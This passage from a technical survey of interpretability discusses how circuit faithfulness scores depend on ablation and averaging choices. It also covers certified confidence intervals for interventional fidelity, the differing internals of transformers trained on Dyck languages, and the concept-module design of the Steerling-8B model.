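All of these comparisons treat the measured effect of an intervention as the truth, but that effect depends on how the researcher intervenes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this matters for circuits. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates how much of the model's logit difference remains:

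$$\frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}\times100$$

Researchers call this score the circuit's faithfulness, although it measures how well the circuit stands in for the model, which is closer to fidelity. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit scored 87 percent in their original test. They replaced each attention head's output with its average over prompts containing three different names, except at the token positions where the circuit uses that head.

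Miller and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives, whereas ablating a single connection changes only what one later component receives from that head. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, and when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside it, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Using activations from another prompt as replacements, instead of an average, lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

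A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89 percent, while the average of the two ratios, 75 and 200 percent, is 138 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

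Miller and colleagues tested whether these are only measurement problems and a single correct circuit exists. They used a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for the positions of the tokens.

This connection carries positional information. If researchers replace its activation with one from another text, the output doesn't change, because the positions are the same in both texts, so the connection isn't counted as part of the circuit. If they set the activation to zero, the model loses the positional information, and the connection is counted as necessary. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found by setting activations to zero as the correct one, and three automatic search methods had failed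 to recover it fully. But those methods replaced activations with ones from other texts, or approximated this. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the circuit defined by that kind of replacement, all three could recover it perfectly.

A similar choice arises with IOI. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over other prompts with names leaves that part working and tests only how the model chooses between names. Researchers should choose the ablation that matches their question, and a score is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

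### What a certified score covers

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes such scores in a form that makes these choices explicit:

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D,\;I\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

where $X$ is an input drawn from a population $\mathcal D$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a population $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The score $\theta$ is the average result over both populations. If either one changes, so does the quantity being measured.

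The paper demonstrates this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, not a transformer. A compressed version, with 256 of the original 512 units in one layer, served as the explanation. The test swapped activations between two images in both networks and checked whether their predictions still agreed. They agreed 98.4 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. A reader who saw only the first figure might expect the compressed network to behave like the original under any swap.

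The paper's main contribution is a way to attach valid confidence intervals to these scores. An ordinary 95 percent interval is valid only if the number of runs was fixed in advance, so researchers who check the result every hundred runs and stop when it looks good will overstate their confidence. The paper's intervals hold at every sample size simultaneously, so researchers can stop early. The method also lets them test suspected failures more often by giving those results less weight. If they try an intervention twice as often as it occurs in $\Pi$, each of its results counts half.

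The paper's test on IOI in GPT-2 Small restored the clean outputs of a circuit's heads during a corrupted run. Restoring thirteen heads recovered an average of 97.2 percent of the lost logit difference, and 357 runs were enough to certify with 95 percent confidence that the average was at least 95 percent. But restoring the three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4 percent. Restoring them supplies the answer directly, so it doesn't test how the model worked out which name to copy.

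The score also cuts off each prompt's recovery at 0 and 100 percent. If a circuit recovers 50 percent on one prompt and 150 percent on another, the ordinary average is 100 percent, but the average after the cutoff is 75 percent. Certification removes uncertainty about the average of the chosen score, but as the paper acknowledges, it can't show that the score measures the right thing or that the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

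### Different internals for the same task

Even a perfect test of one model may reveal little about another model that performs the same task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". Predicting a closing bracket requires knowing the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Programmers would normally keep the unmatched brackets in a stack, and an earlier study had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the most recent unmatched one.

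Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with two kinds of brackets, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. The patterns also depended on the random starting weights. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 for models with positional encodings and 2.27 for models without them. For two completely random patterns, it was 2.85.

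Their theory explains why so many patterns work. Suppose the first layer has already worked out the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions to the second layer's attention output should cancel:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}}=0$$

Here $s_{\text{open}}$ and $s_{\text{close}}$ are the attention scores that the last position gives to the two brackets, and $v_{\text{open}}$ and $v_{\text{close}}$ are their value vectors after subtracting the mean entry. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, which leaves "[", so the next closing bracket has to be "]". The softmax divides all contributions by a common total, but the normalization that follows removes this factor.

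If the two scores are equal, the value vectors must be exact opposites. If the opening bracket gets twice the weight, the closing bracket's value vector must be twice as long. Many attention patterns can therefore solve the task with suitable values, including one that gives every bracket equal weight. Wen and colleagues proved that such a model exists, and the models they trained with attention fixed this way were more than 99 percent accurate. If a uniform attention map is enough for the task, the map can't show which algorithm a model uses.

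Single weight matrices have the same limitation. Wen and colleagues proved that setting selected weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller transformer. This can be done for two quite different targets while keeping any chosen matrix identical in both resulting networks.

However, the trained models were not exactly equivalent. They made some errors on familiar lengths, and their accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Tests on longer sequences could therefore distinguish models that look equally good on short ones. When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to a fixed encoding of type and depth, the models' internals became more alike, and the average difference between their attention patterns fell to 0.24.

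Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research on circuits, which examines how the components of a particular trained model work together. But finding a circuit in one model doesn't show that another model with the same accuracy uses it. A single model can also have more than one correct explanation, as Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer does with its two correct circuits.

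### Training a model to fit its explanations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Méloux and others for the broader claim that explanations computed after training are not identifiable. Madsen and colleagues propose building the explanation into training instead. Their employer, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, for this purpose.

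They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement requires the explanation's scores to predict an intervention's effect to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the intervention to produce the kind of states that occurred in the model's training.

A masked diffusion model is trained on texts in which any share of the tokens may be masked, so an intervention that replaces a token with a mask produces an input similar to the training texts. This helps make the intervention valid and addresses a problem that SHAP has with most language models. It doesn't help with redundant words, such as "superb" and "wonderful" in the same review.

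Steerling-8B's token scores come from Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from the mask's embedding to the actual token's embedding. In training, each position holds either a mask or a token, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of the path clearly meet the validity condition, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a path of states the model was trained on.

For internal features, they insert a concept module between the last layer and the unembedding. It splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

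$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for unlabelled ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The unembedding is linear, so each answer's logit is exactly the sum of what the concepts and the remainder contribute. If "sports" adds 1.2 to the logit of "goal", deleting that contribution and holding the rest fixed lowers the logit by 1.2.

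The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is whatever they leave over. Training therefore has to make the model use the concepts. The model learns to predict labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and training randomly drops the remainder so that the model can't rely on it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can still carry hidden information, as when "sports" also encodes gender. The split also begins with the finished vector, so it doesn't explain how attention and the MLPs produced that vector.

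To measure how much the concept module reduced performance, they trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

They also report that larger training runs predicted concepts more accurately, separated labelled from unlabelled concepts more cleanly, passed more of each prediction through the concepts, and matched the concept directions more closely to their labels. These are the company's own results, and all four concern the concept module rather than whether masking a token changes the output by as much as its score predicts.
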